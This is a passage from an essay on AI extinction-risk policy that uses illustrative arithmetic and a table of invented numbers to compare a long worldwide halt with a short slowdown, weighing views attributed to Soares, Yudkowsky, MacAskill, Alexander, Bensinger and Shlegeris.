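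They do much less to make the risk acceptable. A 36% chance of catastrophe is 18 times the 2% that Scott Aaronson would accept and 360 times a threshold of 1 in 1,000. (The risk would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model, but that model compares launching superintelligence with giving it up forever.) A reader with no confidence in the argument would still be left with the 10%, an invented number that many sceptics would reject. If a sceptic replaces it with 1 in 10,000 but has 30% confidence in the argument, the risk is still 29%. To get below 1 in 1,000, the sceptic has to give the argument less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sound. Few people can honestly claim to be that sure the argument is wrong when several leading AI scientists partly accept it.

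However, the same arithmetic would make any frightening argument look important. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of thirty independent arguments for the end of civilisation would have to put the total risk at about 26%. Alexander's examples of sperm counts and insects raise this problem. Readers can't use the formula to decide how much confidence an argument deserves, so they have to examine the argument itself. For AI, the formula does show that it is much easier to find a weakness in the case for doom than to find grounds for calm.

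### A long halt or a short slowdown

Two people can agree that the risk is unacceptable and still want different policies. Suppose they are choosing between a long worldwide halt and a short slowdown. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the harm each policy does is measured in points, where one point is as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The halt removes 80% of the risk but does 10 points of harm, because it delays cures, requires intrusive enforcement and might start a war. The slowdown removes 30% of the risk and does 1 point of harm. The best policy is the one with the lowest total of remaining risk and harm.

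| Policy | Someone who puts the risk at 90% | Someone who puts it at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 90 | 10 |
| Short slowdown | 63 + 1 = 64 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Long halt | 18 + 10 = 28 | 2 + 10 = 12 |

The pessimist prefers the halt, while the moderate prefers the slowdown and would rather have no restriction than a halt. Both reject the status quo, as Soares says, but their different probabilities lead them to different policies. The halt gives up 9 more points than the slowdown and removes an extra half of the risk, so it is the better choice for anyone who puts the risk above 18%. Someone at Soares's "only" 25% would therefore prefer the halt, like the pessimist.

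The pessimist and the moderate could also choose the same policy without either changing their probability of catastrophe. If the halt itself did 4 points of harm instead of 10, its total for the moderate would be 6, and both would choose the halt. If countries cheated so much that the halt removed only 30% of the risk, its total for the pessimist would be 73, and both would choose the slowdown.

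Pessimists often argue that a short slowdown would achieve almost nothing. Bensinger compares it to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. Suppose he convinces the moderate that a slowdown removes only 2% of the risk. The slowdown's total rises to 10.8, the halt's stays at 12, and the moderate's best choice becomes no restriction. To win a moderate over to the halt, a pessimist has to show that it would work without doing too much harm, because showing that everything else is futile may push the moderate toward no restriction instead.

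Disputes about a halt are largely about the harm it might do and whether it would work. MacAskill fears that stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, so that more of them would be racing when development resumed. In the discussion with Soares, one participant said he does not simply tell officials to stop, because at a 25% risk a badly run campaign could make things worse in many ways. He compared such a campaign to that of left-wing Iranians who were right that the Shah's rule should end but did not get what they had hoped for. Alexander has no doubt that the major powers could enforce a treaty once they had agreed on one, since they have done so with other weapons, but he wishes the book had more on how to get them to agree.

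Moderates can also favour a fairly long delay. One AI safety researcher considered a rule that allows a year's delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Given his view of the danger, a delay of about ten years before anyone builds wildly superhuman AI would probably still pass, especially if AI that people can control were preventing some deaths during the delay, but the much longer pause that MIRI often discusses would not. MacAskill, by contrast, leans slightly towards speeding AI up now, because a scarcity of computing power would then slow the most dangerous stage and society would recognise the danger sooner. He would still want to slow that stage down when it came.

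*AI pause*, an essay in favour of pausing as soon as possible, argues for an early pause without relying on a high estimate of the risk. It says that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that governments that have paused AI once will find it much easier to do so again. In the example, the short slowdown would then also make later ones easier, which might be worth more than the time gained. This argument would not persuade someone who thinks, like MacAskill, that the best time to slow down is later.

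The missing-bound argument lets the pessimist and the moderate agree on one thing without settling their probabilities, though it gives no reason to choose one row of the table over another. Neither believes that a developer could show today that the risk of superintelligence is below 1 in 1,000, so neither can say that a launch would meet that standard. The moderate may not like the consequences. By this moderate's estimate, a slowdown that ended on a fixed date would leave a 7% risk, 70 times the limit, and a rule that really required a bound would keep the technology off the market after that date. If nobody found a bound for thirty years, the moderate's rule would have become the halt that the pessimist supports, with the same losses.

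Shlegeris avoids this difficulty by separating what society should demand from what he expects it to do. He wants developers to meet a very strict standard but does not expect governments to enforce one soon, so he works on measures that would help even if they never do. Yudkowsky and Soares think such measures will fail and that the only useful thing left is to persuade governments to enforce the ban.
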